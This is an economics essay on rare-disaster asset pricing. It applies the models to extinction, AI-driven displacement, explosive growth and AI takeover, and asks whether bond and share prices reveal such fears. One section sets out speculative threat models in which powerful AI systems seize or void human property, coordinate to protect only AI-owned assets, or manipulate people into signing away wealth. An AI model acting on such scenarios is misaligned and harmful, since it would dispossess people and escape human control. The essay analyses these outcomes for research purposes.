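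Economists worked this out while trying to explain why shares had returned so much more than government debt, the gap that Cochrane could match only with a γ of 50. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott made the problem famous in 1985 with US data from 1889 to 1978. Over that period, shares returned 6.98% a year after inflation and short-term government debt returned 0.80%, a gap of 6.18 percentage points. Their model, in which consumption grew a little faster in some years than in others, could explain a gap of only about 0.4 points.

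Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, added a third kind of year, in which consumption crashes. Crashes are very unlikely, and growth always returns to normal the following year, but from the lower level of consumption. Rietz searched for combinations of crash probability, time preference and γ that brought both returns close to their actual values.

| Fall in consumption in a crash | Chance of a crash each year | γ that fits US returns |
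|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4% | about 9 |
| 50% | 0.3% | about 5.3 |
| About 98% | 0.1% | about 1 |

The worst crash needs hardly any risk aversion and would happen once in a thousand years. It would leave only as much output as the economy normally adds in a year, and the survivors would need 255 years of average growth to return output to its earlier level.

To see how a crash enters the interest rate, recall that the price of a safe bond depends on the average weight that investors put on future payments. If a disaster destroys a share b of consumption, marginal utility afterwards is (1 − b)^(−γ) times what it would have been. With a yearly chance p of such a disaster, the average weight rises by p times the increase, (1 − b)^(−γ) − 1. A higher average weight means a higher bond price and so a lower rate:

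r = δ + γg − ½γ²σ² − p(E[(1 − b)^(−γ)] − 1)

The E averages over disasters of different sizes. Suppose there is only one size, with b at 40%, γ at 4 and p at 1%, which means one disaster a century on average. The survivors have 60% of their former consumption, so an extra dollar is worth 0.6^(−4), or 7.7 times as much to them. Subtracting one and multiplying by p gives a fall in the safe rate of 6.7 percentage points. With time preference at 1%, growth at 2% and σ at 1%, as in the earlier illustration, the rate falls from 8.9% to 2.2%.

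### Do disasters of that size happen?

Many economists doubted Rietz's solution because they thought it needed disasters larger and more frequent than those on record. Barro checked by listing every fall of 15% or more in output per person in 35 countries during the twentieth century. He found sixty, excluding five that came from governments cutting their spending when a war ended. That is a 1.7% chance per year for a typical country. The average fall was 29%, and the largest was 64%, in Germany and Greece around the Second World War.

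With these disasters and a γ of 4, the safe rate in Barro's model drops from 12.7% to 3.5%. The gap between the returns on shares and government debt widens from 0.16 points to 3.6, or 5.4 if companies have borrowed half as much as their shares are worth. The fit depends heavily on γ. With a γ of 3, the gap is only 2.4 points even with the borrowing, and the safe rate is 6.1%, while the actual US average is about 1.5%. Barro and Ursua (2011), in *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, extended the data to 28 countries for consumption and 40 for output, and again found that a reasonable γ fits the average gap.

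Barro's model also makes shares more expensive when disasters become more likely. Their price is 9.7 times earnings without disasters, 19.6 times with a 1.7% chance and 37 times with a 2.5% chance. Dividends would fall in a disaster, which makes shares less attractive than bonds, but frightened people want to save more, and shares are one of the few things they can buy. If γ is above 1, the second force wins. (It loses when only one country is in danger and its investors can buy foreign assets.)

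This result for shares is less secure than the one for bonds. In these models, γ sets both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to postpone consumption. Barro (2007), in *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs*, found that people save less under uncertainty because it makes saving less attractive. That would remove the reason for share prices to rise.

In their reply to Rietz, also titled *The Equity Risk Premium*, Mehra and Prescott (1988) proposed a test. If Rietz's theory is right, real interest rates should fall when people become more afraid of disaster and rise when that fear fades. Americans probably feared another depression just after the Second World War and gradually stopped worrying, so rates should have risen as the war receded, but they did not. Mehra and Prescott made the same objection about the fear of nuclear war.

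Barro doubts that the end of the war made people more afraid of a depression, and he looks instead at interest rates during wars. His estimate of the expected real rate on short-term US debt fell from 6.3% in 1860 to −6.6% in 1864, and from 2.6% in 1914 to −5.7% in 1918. It was also low in the Second World War, but not in the Vietnam War. In most other models, heavy government spending in wartime raises rates, so the pattern supports the theory.

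This evidence is weak, though. For the years before 1947, Barro had to guess expected inflation from the previous year's inflation, and wartime price controls hid some of the actual inflation. His most recent case has better data, but the cause of the fall in yields is unclear. The yield on ten-year inflation-linked bonds averaged 3.8% in the years before the attacks of September 2001 and 2.2% in the four years after, but it had already fallen from 4.2% to 3.3% between May 2000 and August 2001, perhaps because the internet boom had ended.

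Later models let the danger change from year to year, partly to explain why share prices swing so much. Models with a constant danger produce share prices that are far too steady. Gabaix's *Variable Rare Disasters* varies how much of an asset's value a disaster would destroy, while Wachter's *Can Time-Varying Risk of Rare Disasters Explain Aggregate Stock Market Volatility?* varies the probability of a disaster.

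Barro estimated that if p, the yearly probability of a disaster, typically moved by about a third of a percentage point in a year, say from 1.7% to 2%, that would be enough to match the swings in the ratio of share prices to earnings. The same change would move the safe rate by about 1.8 points, while a 10% chance of extinction within thirty years adds about 0.35 points. If Barro is right, ordinary changes in how much people worry about depressions and wars could move the safe rate about five times as much as that extinction risk would, enough to hide its effect.

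### From near-total loss to total loss

The disaster term grows quickly as the loss gets larger. The table keeps p at 1% and γ at 4.

| Share of consumption lost | Value of an extra dollar to survivors, compared with before | Change in the safe rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 times | −1.4 |
| 40% | 7.7 times | −6.7 |
| 60% | 39 times | −38 |
| 80% | 625 times | −624 |
| 99% | 100 million times | −100 million |
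| Everybody dies | nobody is left to value it | +1 |

The interest rate falls without limit as b approaches 100%. If nobody survives, the weight on the disaster is zero instead of (1 − b)^(−γ), so the term becomes −p(0 − 1) = p. The rate therefore rises by p, which is the extinction hazard from the earlier formula for the interest rate.

Even the middle rows give unbelievable rates. With the other numbers from the earlier example, a 60% loss gives a safe rate of −29%, so investors would pay about $1.34 today for a dollar next year. Anyone with storage space could do better by buying tinned food and keeping it for the year.

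As the last row shows, the safe interest rate can rise even as investors become more pessimistic. If they go from expecting a 1% yearly chance of a 40% loss to expecting a 1% yearly chance of extinction, the rate rises by 7.7 percentage points.

The effects of the two dangers on interest rates can also cancel. Someone who sees a 1% yearly chance of extinction and a 0.15% yearly chance of a disaster with a 40% loss wants the same interest rate as someone who fears neither. In principle, an outsider could use the risk premium on shares to tell these two people apart, since extinction risk doesn't change it and the smaller disaster raises it by about 0.4 percentage points on Barro's formula. But Rietz notes that the average US premium over ninety years has a standard error of 1.76 percentage points, so a difference of 0.4 would be too small to detect.

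Several assumptions combine to produce the break, most importantly that marginal utility is c^(−γ), which grows without limit as consumption c approaches zero. Setting c = 0 describes a living person who has nothing and would pay any price for a little consumption, but after extinction nobody is in that position.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) covers both kinds of disaster in one model. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and an outline, and AI agents produced most of the rest. In one version, AI makes the economy ten times larger but cuts the typical household's share so sharply that its consumption halves. With only a 0.5% chance of this each year, shares of AI companies have no finite price, because their dividends jump just when the household most needs the money. Extinction has the opposite effect, because the shares then pay nothing and that state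 drops out of the price calculation. Chen says in the preface that leaving consumption after extinction undefined would have been cleaner than setting it to zero.

The models also use a single person to represent everyone, so either everybody survives or nobody does. Suppose instead that a disaster kills most people and leaves the rest with 60% of their former consumption. An investor who cares only about herself multiplies the 7.7 by her chance of surviving. If that chance is 13%, the product is one and the disaster doesn't change the interest rate she wants. A higher chance means the disaster lowers the rate, and a lower chance means it raises the rate. The effect changes gradually with her chance of surviving and passes through zero without a jump.

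The example is less reassuring at larger losses. If survivors kept only 1% of their consumption, a one-in-100-million chance of surviving would be enough to make the investor want bonds, though this mostly shows that the formula means little for losses that large.

Finally, the simplest models treat output as a perishable crop that nobody can store or invest. Barro also tried a version in which people can turn output into new capital, some of which a disaster destroys. In that version, a 1% chance of a 40% loss lowers the safe rate by 3.1 percentage points instead of 6.7, but the rate still falls without limit as the loss approaches 100%.

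### When the government pays only part of its debt

The interest rate formula assumes that the bond pays in full after the disaster, but governments in ruined countries often don't pay in full. Barro counts partial defaults in 25 of his 60 disasters, usually because inflation destroyed the value of the debt. In the Great Depression, short-term government debt returned an average of 7.5% a year after inflation, while shares lost 15.3% a year. But in the Second World War, short-term government debt lost 18% a year in the five countries with good data, which was worse than shares.

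Barro therefore gives the government a chance q of defaulting when a disaster comes. He assumes that a default wipes out the same share of the debt as the disaster does of consumption, because that roughly matches what happened in wars. The disaster term becomes

−p((1 − q)E[(1 − b)^(−γ)] + qE[(1 − b)^(1−γ)] − 1)

The exponent 1 − γ appears because each unit of debt pays only 1 − b after a default. With q at 0.4, his estimate from the historical record, the 40% disaster lowers the safe rate by 5.5 points, compared with 6.7 without default. If a disaster always led to default, the rate would fall by 3.6 points.

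A larger default can reverse the direction. In the 40% disaster, a bond that repays a fraction s of its value is worth 7.7 × s to the survivors, where full repayment in a normal year is worth 1. The disaster therefore lowers the bond's interest rate only if s is above 13%. If the government repudiates all of its debt, the rate rises by 1 point, as it would for extinction, because the bond is worth nothing to its holders in either case.

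Barro uses this to answer the objection about nuclear war. A greater danger of war raises p, but it also raises q because governments would probably default after a nuclear exchange, so the rate could rise or fall. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the theory harder to test. In his model, a rise in p from 1.7% to 1.8% lowers the rate unless q also rises from 40% to about 49%, and nobody can observe either probability.

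### How large are the disasters that prices imply?

Barro took the size of disasters from history and checked whether prices fit. Pindyck and Wang instead started with US data from 1947 to 2008, including interest rates, investment and the pattern of share returns, and estimated what kind of shocks would produce them. They got a tail exponent of 23.17, which makes large losses very rare, and Hanson used it in his calculation. He then replaced it with 6.27, which Barro and Tao Jin had estimated from actual falls in consumption. Their estimate for output was 6.86.

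The next table gives the chance over two centuries of at least one shock that destroys more than a given share of capital. Hanson computed the first two columns of results from Pindyck and Wang's formula in his Overcoming Bias post, except for the last entry in the first of these columns, which was too small for him to mention.

| Loss of capital | Exponent 23.17 | Exponent 6.27, same number of shocks | Exponent 6.27, fewer shocks |
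|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 1.6 in 100,000 | 85% | 11% |
| More than 80% | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| More than 95% | 1 in 10^28 | 1 in a million | 1 in 15 million |

The middle column uses two estimates that do not fit together. Hanson combined an exponent estimated from large contractions with Pindyck and Wang's rate of 0.734 shocks a year, most of which are small. Together, these imply a loss of 15% or more about once every four years, and the United States has had nowhere near that many. The last column uses a lower shock rate, chosen so that losses of 15% or more occur at a rate of 1.7% a year, which is what Barro found, as did Pindyck and Wang. This lowers the chance of losing half from 85% to 11%.

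Even this may understate the danger. *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Jin, 2009) reports an exponent near 5 for the largest disasters, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 to 7. The gap between the returns on shares and safe debt is finite only if the exponent minus one is greater than γ. Otherwise, as disasters get larger, their importance to survivors grows too fast for their falling probability to offset it, and the gap becomes infinite. With an exponent of 5, Barro's earlier γ of 4 is already at that limit. Barro and Jin settle on a γ close to 3, which produces a gap of about 5 percentage points. The most extreme disasters therefore account for much of the gap in the model, although there are very few of them in the data.

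Options on share indexes offer a more direct measure, because their prices depend on how far investors think shares might fall. Barro had suggested using them, and credited Gabaix with the idea. The economists David Backus, Mikhail Chernov and Ian Martin later compared option prices with the macroeconomic record and concluded that options imply smaller probabilities of extreme outcomes. Investors may think that the twentieth century was unusually violent, or they may doubt that a deep put option would pay after a real collapse. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues also found that the puts people trade have strike prices well above the levels shares would fall to in such disasters.

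None of these estimates can extend to total loss. Pindyck and Wang's formula contains the factor (1 − L)^α, where L is the loss, so it would give zero for a 100% loss regardless of the data. Barro's largest disaster is a loss of 64%, and he could measure it only because people in Germany and Greece were still keeping statistics afterwards. His count leaves out Russia, whose revolution also wiped out shareholders. Options cannot cover total loss either, because a payment after extinction adds nothing to their price.

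Pindyck and Wang used interest rates, which a fear of extinction would raise, but their method would most likely have counted that rise as ordinary impatience.

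## Extinction, AI takeover and explosive growth compared

Transformative AI can refer to several futures, in which an investor might be dead, alive but without her savings, or so rich that another dollar hardly matters. How each outcome affects prices depends on who is alive, whether anyone honours property rights, how much an extra dollar is worth and which assets pay.

For a claim that makes one payment on a future date, the pricing formula combines these by multiplying the payment in each possible future by the value of an extra dollar there. If this product is larger in the outcome than in an ordinary future, the claim gains value as the outcome becomes more likely. If it is smaller, the claim loses value.

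Suppose AI might make everybody ten times richer, and γ is 2. An extra dollar in that future would be worth a hundredth of what it is worth in an ordinary one. A bond pays the same in both futures, so its price falls by about 1% for each percentage point of probability that investors give to the rich future. Shares in an AI company would rise only if they paid more than a hundred times as much in the rich future as in the ordinary one.

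The table shows which way prices should move when investors come to think an outcome more likely.

| Outcome | Who is alive, and do claims pay? | Worth of an extra dollar | Safe bonds | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | Nobody is alive | Nothing | Down | Down | Down |
| Takeover that voids human property | Some or all people are alive, but claims pay nothing | Perhaps a great deal | Down | Down | Down |
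| Disempowerment in which shareholders keep their claims | People are alive and claims pay | Less, if shareholders get richer | Down | Up or down | Up or down |
| Job and income displacement | People are alive and claims pay | Much more, for those who lose income | Up | Up strongly | Up a little, but down for firms that AI replaces |
| Shared explosive growth | People are alive and claims pay | Less | Down | Up only if profits far outgrow the economy | Down if γ is above 1, up if it is below 1 |
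| Abundance in which money loses its value | People are alive and claims pay | Almost nothing | Down | Down | Down |

Safe bonds lose value in five of the six rows, although the outcomes range from everyone's death to the end of scarcity. A takeover that voids human property has the same effect on prices as extinction, but for a different reason. Destitute survivors might value an extra dollar a hundred times as much, but that doesn't raise the price of an asset that will pay them nothing.

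An AI system could produce this result without abolishing shares. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers an economy in which the income from AI goes to the AI instead of to the company's human owners. The AI might have legal personhood, act through human "puppets" or break the law. Shareholders would still own the company on paper but receive nothing from it.

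Someone who expects to survive a takeover but lose her savings has one reason to prepare that a person expecting extinction lacks. She might buy tools, food or remote land that she could keep without a court's help. Demand for such things could in principle show which outcome people fear, which bond and share prices cannot do.

### Would property survive a takeover?

The blog post *on owning galaxies* disputes the idea that today's shareholders in AI companies will own moons and planets. It argues that property rights are entries in government databases and hold only because somebody with enough power enforces them. The Spanish, for example, used better weapons to take the Aztecs' gold. An AI system stronger than every government would not need to respect records of share ownership.

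Having many AI systems instead of one might not protect human property. The systems could find it useful to respect each other's property but not humans', much as countries find it better to follow international law than to fight. Even an AI system that honoured every contract could persuade people to sign away what they owned. According to the post, a benevolent AI probably wouldn't protect shareholders either, since it would have no reason to preserve the existing distribution of wealth.

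The blogger Scott Alexander replied in the comments on *on owning galaxies* that property might well survive if AI systems do what their developers intend. He argued that the people in charge would be rich and attached to the existing order, and that nobody would have time to organize a revolution. But he also wrote that if AI is misaligned, "obviously nobody gets anything." His argument that shareholders might keep their property therefore applies to growth under human control but not to a hostile AI takeover.

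In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi goes further, arguing that even AI systems far more powerful than people might leave human property alone if they own property too. If a coalition of AI systems robbed the humans, each member would have to wonder whether it was next. Others would stop working and investing, so there would be less to buy. An AI system that cared only about paperclips might do better by earning money and buying them than by risking a war. Assadi compares this to Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of non-federal wealth. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it, but that would frighten property owners across the country.

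Assadi names three conditions under which the argument fails. A single AI system far ahead of everyone else would not have to worry about frightening others. AI systems that coordinated perfectly would not need property rules to keep the peace among themselves. And AI systems might settle on a rule that protects only AI-owned property. He thinks the first is unlikely, giving only a 5–10% chance to an explosion in AI ability driven by software improving itself. He expects gradual integration instead, in which AI systems come to depend on the existing legal system.

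His historical cases give some support to the idea that speed matters. The British did not confiscate all property in India, and some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. In Tasmania, where Europeans suddenly met a small society with very little technology and no authorities to negotiate with, the inhabitants lost everything.

Another of his examples works less well. The Bolsheviks abolished most private property after 1917, the economy collapsed, and Lenin brought back limited markets within a few years. This shows that a complex economy needs some secure property, but the former owners did not get their factories back, and the Soviet government did not resume payments on the Tsarist bonds. AI systems could likewise seize human assets, find that they needed property rights, and restore those rights for different owners.

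In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that current law traps humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AI systems make contracts and hold property, because continuing trade would give both sides something to lose. They concede that such rights are "not a panacea." Assadi objects that the proposal assumes AI systems will want to buy human labour, which may not remain true.

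Nobody can settle from history whether human financial claims would survive an AI takeover, but investors have to take a view on it. Suppose interest is zero and a dollar is equally useful in every outcome in which people are alive. An investor who sees a 10% chance of a takeover that voids all claims would pay 90 cents for the promise of a dollar. An investor who sees a 20% chance of a takeover, but thinks human claims would survive half the time, would pay the same. Holders of Tsarist bonds could hope that the French government would pay them, but a worldwide takeover would leave no outside government to do so.

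### When shareholders keep their claims

The pricing formula does not depend on who governs. If AI systems ran the world without any human say, and shareholders received ten times their former income, bonds would fall. AI shares would rise if their payments grew enough. Both would happen just as they would if the same growth occurred under human control. Share prices could therefore rise on news that people were about to lose control of their future permanently.

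Many people would not share in those payments. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that once machines can do all work, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital, compared with 20% to 40% in developed countries in the past. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. The poorest half of the population holds about half of its wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and Trammell expects an ordinary house to gain little from automation. For these people, the same event would mean displacement, a fall in income while the economy grows.

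Public shareholders might miss out too, even if an AI company succeeds. Chow and colleagues point out that the company might limit its own profits, as OpenAI did at the time, the government might nationalize it, or it might not be listed on any exchange. Trammell reports that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and he expects the rise to continue. Outsiders struggle to value a company whose main asset is secret technology, so large private investors, who can investigate it, are willing to pay more.

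### AI shares as insurance against AI

A worker who fears that AI will take her income might buy shares in AI companies, because they would pay most when she needed the money. Chen builds an asset-pricing model around this motive. A typical household buys public shares and determines their prices. A separate group of AI owners holds founders' stakes and shares in young private firms, which the household cannot buy. Some of the most valuable firms may not exist yet. Public AI shares are therefore the household's only insurance, and they provide only partial cover.

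Each year there is a chance p of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. The main example uses the following numbers:

- Total consumption grows by 2% in an ordinary year and jumps by a further 50% in a singularity.
- The household's share of that total halves in a singularity, so its own consumption falls by 25%.
- AI shares start with 15% of all public dividends, and each singularity gives them a fifth of what the other companies had.
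- Time preference β is 0.96 and γ is 4.
- A fraction ξ of singularities kill everybody, and then no asset pays anything.

In the first singularity that people survive, AI shares go from 15% to 32% of a total that is 1.5 times as large, so their dividends grow to 3.2 times their previous size. Other companies go from 85% to 68%, so their dividends grow to 1.2 times their previous size. The household is poorer, so an extra dollar is worth 0.75^(−4), or 3.16, times as much to it as before. Multiplying dividend growth by this factor gives 10.1 for AI shares and 3.8 for the others, compared with 1 without a singularity. The danger of a singularity therefore raises the value of both kinds of share, but it raises the value of AI shares far more.

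The price of a share, as a multiple of its yearly dividend, is

price ÷ dividend = A ÷ (1 − A)

where A is today's value of next year's dividend, for each dollar of this year's:

A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × worth of a dollar × growth of dividends in a singularity]

With p at 1% and no extinction risk, A for the other companies is 0.905 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 3.16 × 1.2), or 0.930, which gives a price of 13.3 times dividends. If there were no chance of a singularity, all shares would cost 9.5 times dividends.

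AI shares are harder to price because each further singularity raises their dividends by less. The first multiplies them by 3.2 and the second by 2.1. Chen accounts for this in the published figures by working backwards from a distant future in which AI companies pay nearly all dividends. Ignoring this decline would give a price of 76 times dividends when p is 1%, nearly three times the correct figure of 26.5.

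| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares, no extinction | Other shares, no extinction | Ratio | AI shares, 20% of singularities fatal | Other shares, 20% fatal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 10.2 | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.2% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 13.8 | 10.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.8% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 | 17.4 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

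Extinction narrows the gap between the two kinds of share because AI shares earn their premium only in singularities that leave the household alive. If a fifth of singularities are fatal, the 10.1 for AI shares drops to 8.1 and the 3.8 for other shares drops to 3.0, which shrinks the gap by a fifth. This is consistent with Andrews and Farboodi's result that extinction risk alone does not change the ratio of two payments due on the same date. Chen keeps the total chance of a singularity fixed, so a higher chance of extinction means a lower chance of displacement, which does affect the ratio.

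Chen offers only loose evidence that this premium exists. Since 2015, the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500. This fits a model in which AI shares are worth 1.3 to 2 times as much, relative to dividends, as other shares. But the NASDAQ includes many companies that have little to do with AI, the S&P 500 includes many that do, and some of the difference comes from faster earnings growth. The model's price levels of 10 or 13 times dividends are also far too low, since the S&P 500 has recently traded at more than 50 times its dividends.

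AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen picked the best of five drafts, the agents tested and rewrote it in a loop, and he corrected a handful of errors by hand. The figures for a 1% chance of a singularity without extinction follow from the stated parameters, but Chen admits in the preface that Proposition 3 is wrong as written and that the agents responsible for finding errors missed it.

Under Proposition 3, a household that cannot insure itself against displacement may block AI development that would benefit society overall, but would not if it could buy private AI shares. Chen says that the proposition holds only if extinction is left out, and blames his own instructions for including it. Extinction is hard to fit into the model because, with γ above 1, the standard formula gives every living standard a negative utility. The paper assigns extinction a utility of zero, which ranks it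 above any life. If extinction were instead treated as zero consumption, the formula would give minus infinity, and the household would block AI whatever shares it could buy.

The theory of AI shares as insurance also depends on who sets their prices. The household in Chen's model loses from a singularity, but people who already own a lot of shares might gain from one and so would not need the insurance. Trammell reports a Gini coefficient of well over 0.9 for ownership of public shares, where 1 means one person owns everything. If these large shareholders set share prices, the premium could be much smaller than in Chen's table.

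Bonds may be in the opposite position. Caleb Maresca of New York University models an economy in which AI automates most labour and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. The safe interest rate still falls to near zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain how this can happen. Good news about AI can shift wealth towards people who hold risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. Chen does not price a bond, but his numbers also imply a lower interest rate. With p at 1% and no extinction, the price of a one-year bond rises by about 2% because a dollar is worth more after a singularity.

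The two models make different predictions about shares. In Maresca's model, the risk premium rises from 6% to over 20%, whereas in the other, people who value shares as insurance should accept a lower return.

### Growth for everybody, and money that buys little

The same technology can move bond prices in either direction, depending on how a government shares the gains. In Chen's tenfold singularity, which halves the household's consumption, an extra dollar is worth 16 times as much to the household as before. If the government taxes 30% of the AI owners' consumption and wastes 27% of the revenue, the household instead consumes 3.5 times as much as before, and an extra dollar is worth about 1/150 of what it was. The singularity therefore raises bond prices without the tax and lowers them with it.

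Growth that makes everybody richer raises dividends but makes each extra dollar worth less to shareholders, so share prices could rise or fall. If consumption and dividends both grow tenfold, the payment is ten times as large and a dollar is worth 10^(−γ) as much. With γ at 2, the product is 0.1, so shares lose value even though dividends have soared. With γ at 1 it is exactly 1, and with γ at 0.5 it is 3.2, so shares gain. Chow and colleagues report that macroeconomists often choose values that correspond to a γ above 1 in this calculation, while finance researchers typically choose values that correspond to a γ below 1. (One sentence in their 2023 draft states the condition backwards, but the example that follows it is right.)

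With still more growth, money might stop mattering. If people are a thousand times richer and γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth a millionth of what it was. The formula never reaches zero, so it can only approximate a post-scarcity society, where an extra dollar would be worth nothing.

There are good reasons to doubt that money would become useless. People may keep inventing things worth buying, and Chow and colleagues cite work by Trammell showing that this can keep marginal utility high however much consumption grows. People may also care mainly about having more than others, in which case general growth would leave them wanting another dollar as much as before. Under either assumption, expecting growth would not raise interest rates, but expecting extinction still would.

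Some things also stay scarce however productive AI becomes, and their owners could do very well. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Alexander cites in his reply, the stock market booms and "everyone has 'enough'", but penthouses in Manhattan move further out of reach. Land might become more valuable if AI can replace workers but not land, though Chow and colleagues warn that higher interest rates and the risk of extinction would pull its price down.

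### How much warning investors get

The objection that nobody can collect on a correct prediction is strongest for sudden extinction, because an investor has no time even to resell her contract to a more worried buyer. A sudden takeover that voids property rights leaves her alive but equally unable to profit.

The objection is weakest for slow displacement, because banks, courts and exchanges keep working while incomes change. Early in 2026, shares of financial firms, property brokers, freight companies and data providers fell sharply within weeks as investors began to fear that AI would disrupt their businesses, according to the asset manager Robeco's *Divergent*. Anyone who had bet against those companies could take the profit and spend it. If investors widely expected displacement, the relative prices of companies should reflect it, so calm prices would be evidence that they did not.

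A gradual takeover lies between these cases, and its effect on prices could change along the way. The share in the earlier example costs $100 and pays $4 a year, and its first ten years of dividends account for $33 of the price. If everybody knew that AI systems would seize all property in exactly ten years, the share would be worth $33 today. But the years before the seizure might be very profitable. If the company's dividends tripled at once and stayed on that higher path until the seizure, the share would be worth $99, so its price would barely change.

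The price-dividend ratio would be more revealing, since it would fall from 25 to about 8. But fear of displacement raises the ratio in Chen's model, while fear of seizure lowers it, so if investors expected both, it could take almost any value in between.

A warning period also gives well-informed traders a chance to sell before the end, but each of them needs a buyer who is less worried or who plans to sell even sooner. How much the profit is worth to them depends on how long they have to spend it. Suppose an investor who normally spends $50,000 a year makes $500,000 from a correct bet on the takeover. If money keeps working for ten more years, she can spend $100,000 a year, and with γ at 2 an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to her as it was before the bet. If she has only one year, she spends $550,000, and an extra dollar is worth 1/121 as much.

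## Whether people who expect the end would save less and push up interest rates

Someone who bets on a disaster has to collect her winnings and spend them in whatever time is left, but a borrower gets her money first and repays only if humanity still exists when the loan is due. The main reply to the usual objection therefore concerns saving and borrowing. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that people who expect extinction have no reason to save, so they save less and borrow more, which makes money to lend scarce and pushes up interest rates.

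### How one household's fear becomes an interest rate

Suppose a woman earns $50,000 a year and expects to do so for the next forty years. She has no savings, she is not impatient, and she can borrow or save as much as she likes at zero interest. Her γ is 1. If she sees no danger, her best plan is to spend $50,000 every year.

Now she comes to believe that there is a 2% chance of extinction each year. That implies a one-in-three chance that she won't be alive in twenty years, so she moves some of her later spending forward. Her best plan is now to start by spending about $72,600 a year and cut that by 2% a year, to about $32,600 at the end. She borrows for almost nineteen years and by then owes about $198,000.

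If everybody follows this plan, there is nobody to borrow from. Suppose too that the economy's output is fixed and cannot be stored. People cannot all spend more than the economy produces, so the interest rate rises until they stop trying. At a rate of 2%, the extra cost of a loan exactly offsets the chance of never having to repay it, and the woman goes back to spending $50,000 every year. An observer would see the effect of her fear only in the interest rate.

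The general formula is the one from the earlier sections without its term for uncertainty. Economists call it the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + h + γg

In the example, time preference δ and growth g are zero, so the real interest rate r equals the hazard rate h. A 2% hazard adds two percentage points to the rate, whatever the other terms are. Growth can have a much larger effect. Chow and colleagues calculate that with a γ of 1 and time preference of 1%, growth of 30% a year would mean a real rate of 31%.

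They also find that a higher risk of death raises the rate in all the main families of models that economists use for interest rates, including some where people cannot borrow freely and some where generations overlap. This result still depends on people acting on the danger.

### If people can use up capital

Output is not fixed. People can consume more now by letting machines and buildings wear out, in which case spending changes before the interest rate does.

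*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) includes a case in which households expect AI to raise productivity growth from 1.8% to 30% a year at some unknown date. They want to enjoy part of that wealth early, so for the first 5 to 12 years they consume more than the economy produces and use up capital. The one-year interest rate is about 3.1%, barely above the 2.8% it would be if nobody expected AI. The thirty-year rate is 5.7% or 7.2%, depending on which forecast of AI's arrival households believe.

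Suppose a permanent 2% hazard of extinction appears, with the same numbers for production and time preference. On the first day, the amount of capital and its return are unchanged, so the one-year rate stays near 2.8%. Spending jumps, then shrinks by about 0.2% a year instead of growing by 1.8%. As capital runs down, the return on what remains rises, and the interest rate rises with it. The rate ends up at 4.9%, about two points higher, but by then capital is 40% lower and output 17% lower than they would have been without the hazard.

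In Maresca's model, households can consume their existing factories, while real people can only stop building new ones. If capital wears out at 2.5% a year, as the model assumes, it would take about twelve years without any investment to fall 40% behind where it would otherwise have been. During that time, people could not spend as much as they wanted, so the interest rate would rise sooner than in the model. The real effect is probably somewhere between Maresca's result and that of a model in which people can consume only each year's harvest.

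In either case, long-term rates are a better measure of this fear than short-term rates, because they include the later years. Chow and colleagues prefer long-term rates because they expect high real rates to go with high growth over decades. Over a few years, a central bank can push the real rate up and slow the economy, so high rates go with low growth.

### Would people bother?

People gain little by acting on a small risk. Suppose the same woman has thirty years of income ahead of her and sees a 10% chance of extinction in that time. At zero interest, her best plan is to start by spending about $52,700 a year and end at about $47,400. Switching to that plan is worth as much to her as a raise of $23 a year. Few people would redo their budget for $23, but if nobody does, the interest rate won't rise by the 0.35 percentage points the formula gives.

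Some people object on principle to borrowing in expectation of the end. They cite an idea from card games called "playing to your outs". A player who will lose unless the next card is an ace should play as if it will be an ace, since her choices make no difference otherwise. Likewise, they say, a sensible person plans for the futures in which she is alive, and in those futures she will have to repay what she borrowed.

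This is good advice for choices that matter only later, such as which shares to hold for retirement, but not for deciding how much to spend today. If the woman spends an extra $22,600 this year, she enjoys it whether or not humanity survives, so she should also consider the futures that end badly. Spending the money on research that makes AI safer would have the same effect on interest rates, because she would still not be saving it.

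The card player's rule may still correctly describe how people behave. Someone who always plans to survive ends up with more money in every future where she survives, as Ben did when he and Ana disagreed about extinction. If most investors think like this, they could believe h is well above zero without that belief affecting the interest rate.

Chow and colleagues answer that their argument holds even if households are completely short-sighted, as long as traders in financial markets are not, and they cite a model of this kind by Dupraz, Le Bihan and Matheron. This answer is convincing for economic growth. When a boom arrives, even short-sighted households will feel rich and spend more, so short-term rates will rise. Traders who expect this will sell long-term bonds today, which raises long-term rates.

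This argument is much less convincing for extinction. Suppose households ignore the danger, so a one-year loan costs 1%, and a ten-year bond yields 1.5%. A trader who is sure of the danger can borrow at 1% every year to hold the bond. If humanity survives, she earns half a percentage point a year. If it does not, the bond and her debt vanish together. So she buys, and traders like her push the bond's yield back towards 1%. The danger therefore raises interest rates only if it makes somebody spend more, however well traders foresee it.

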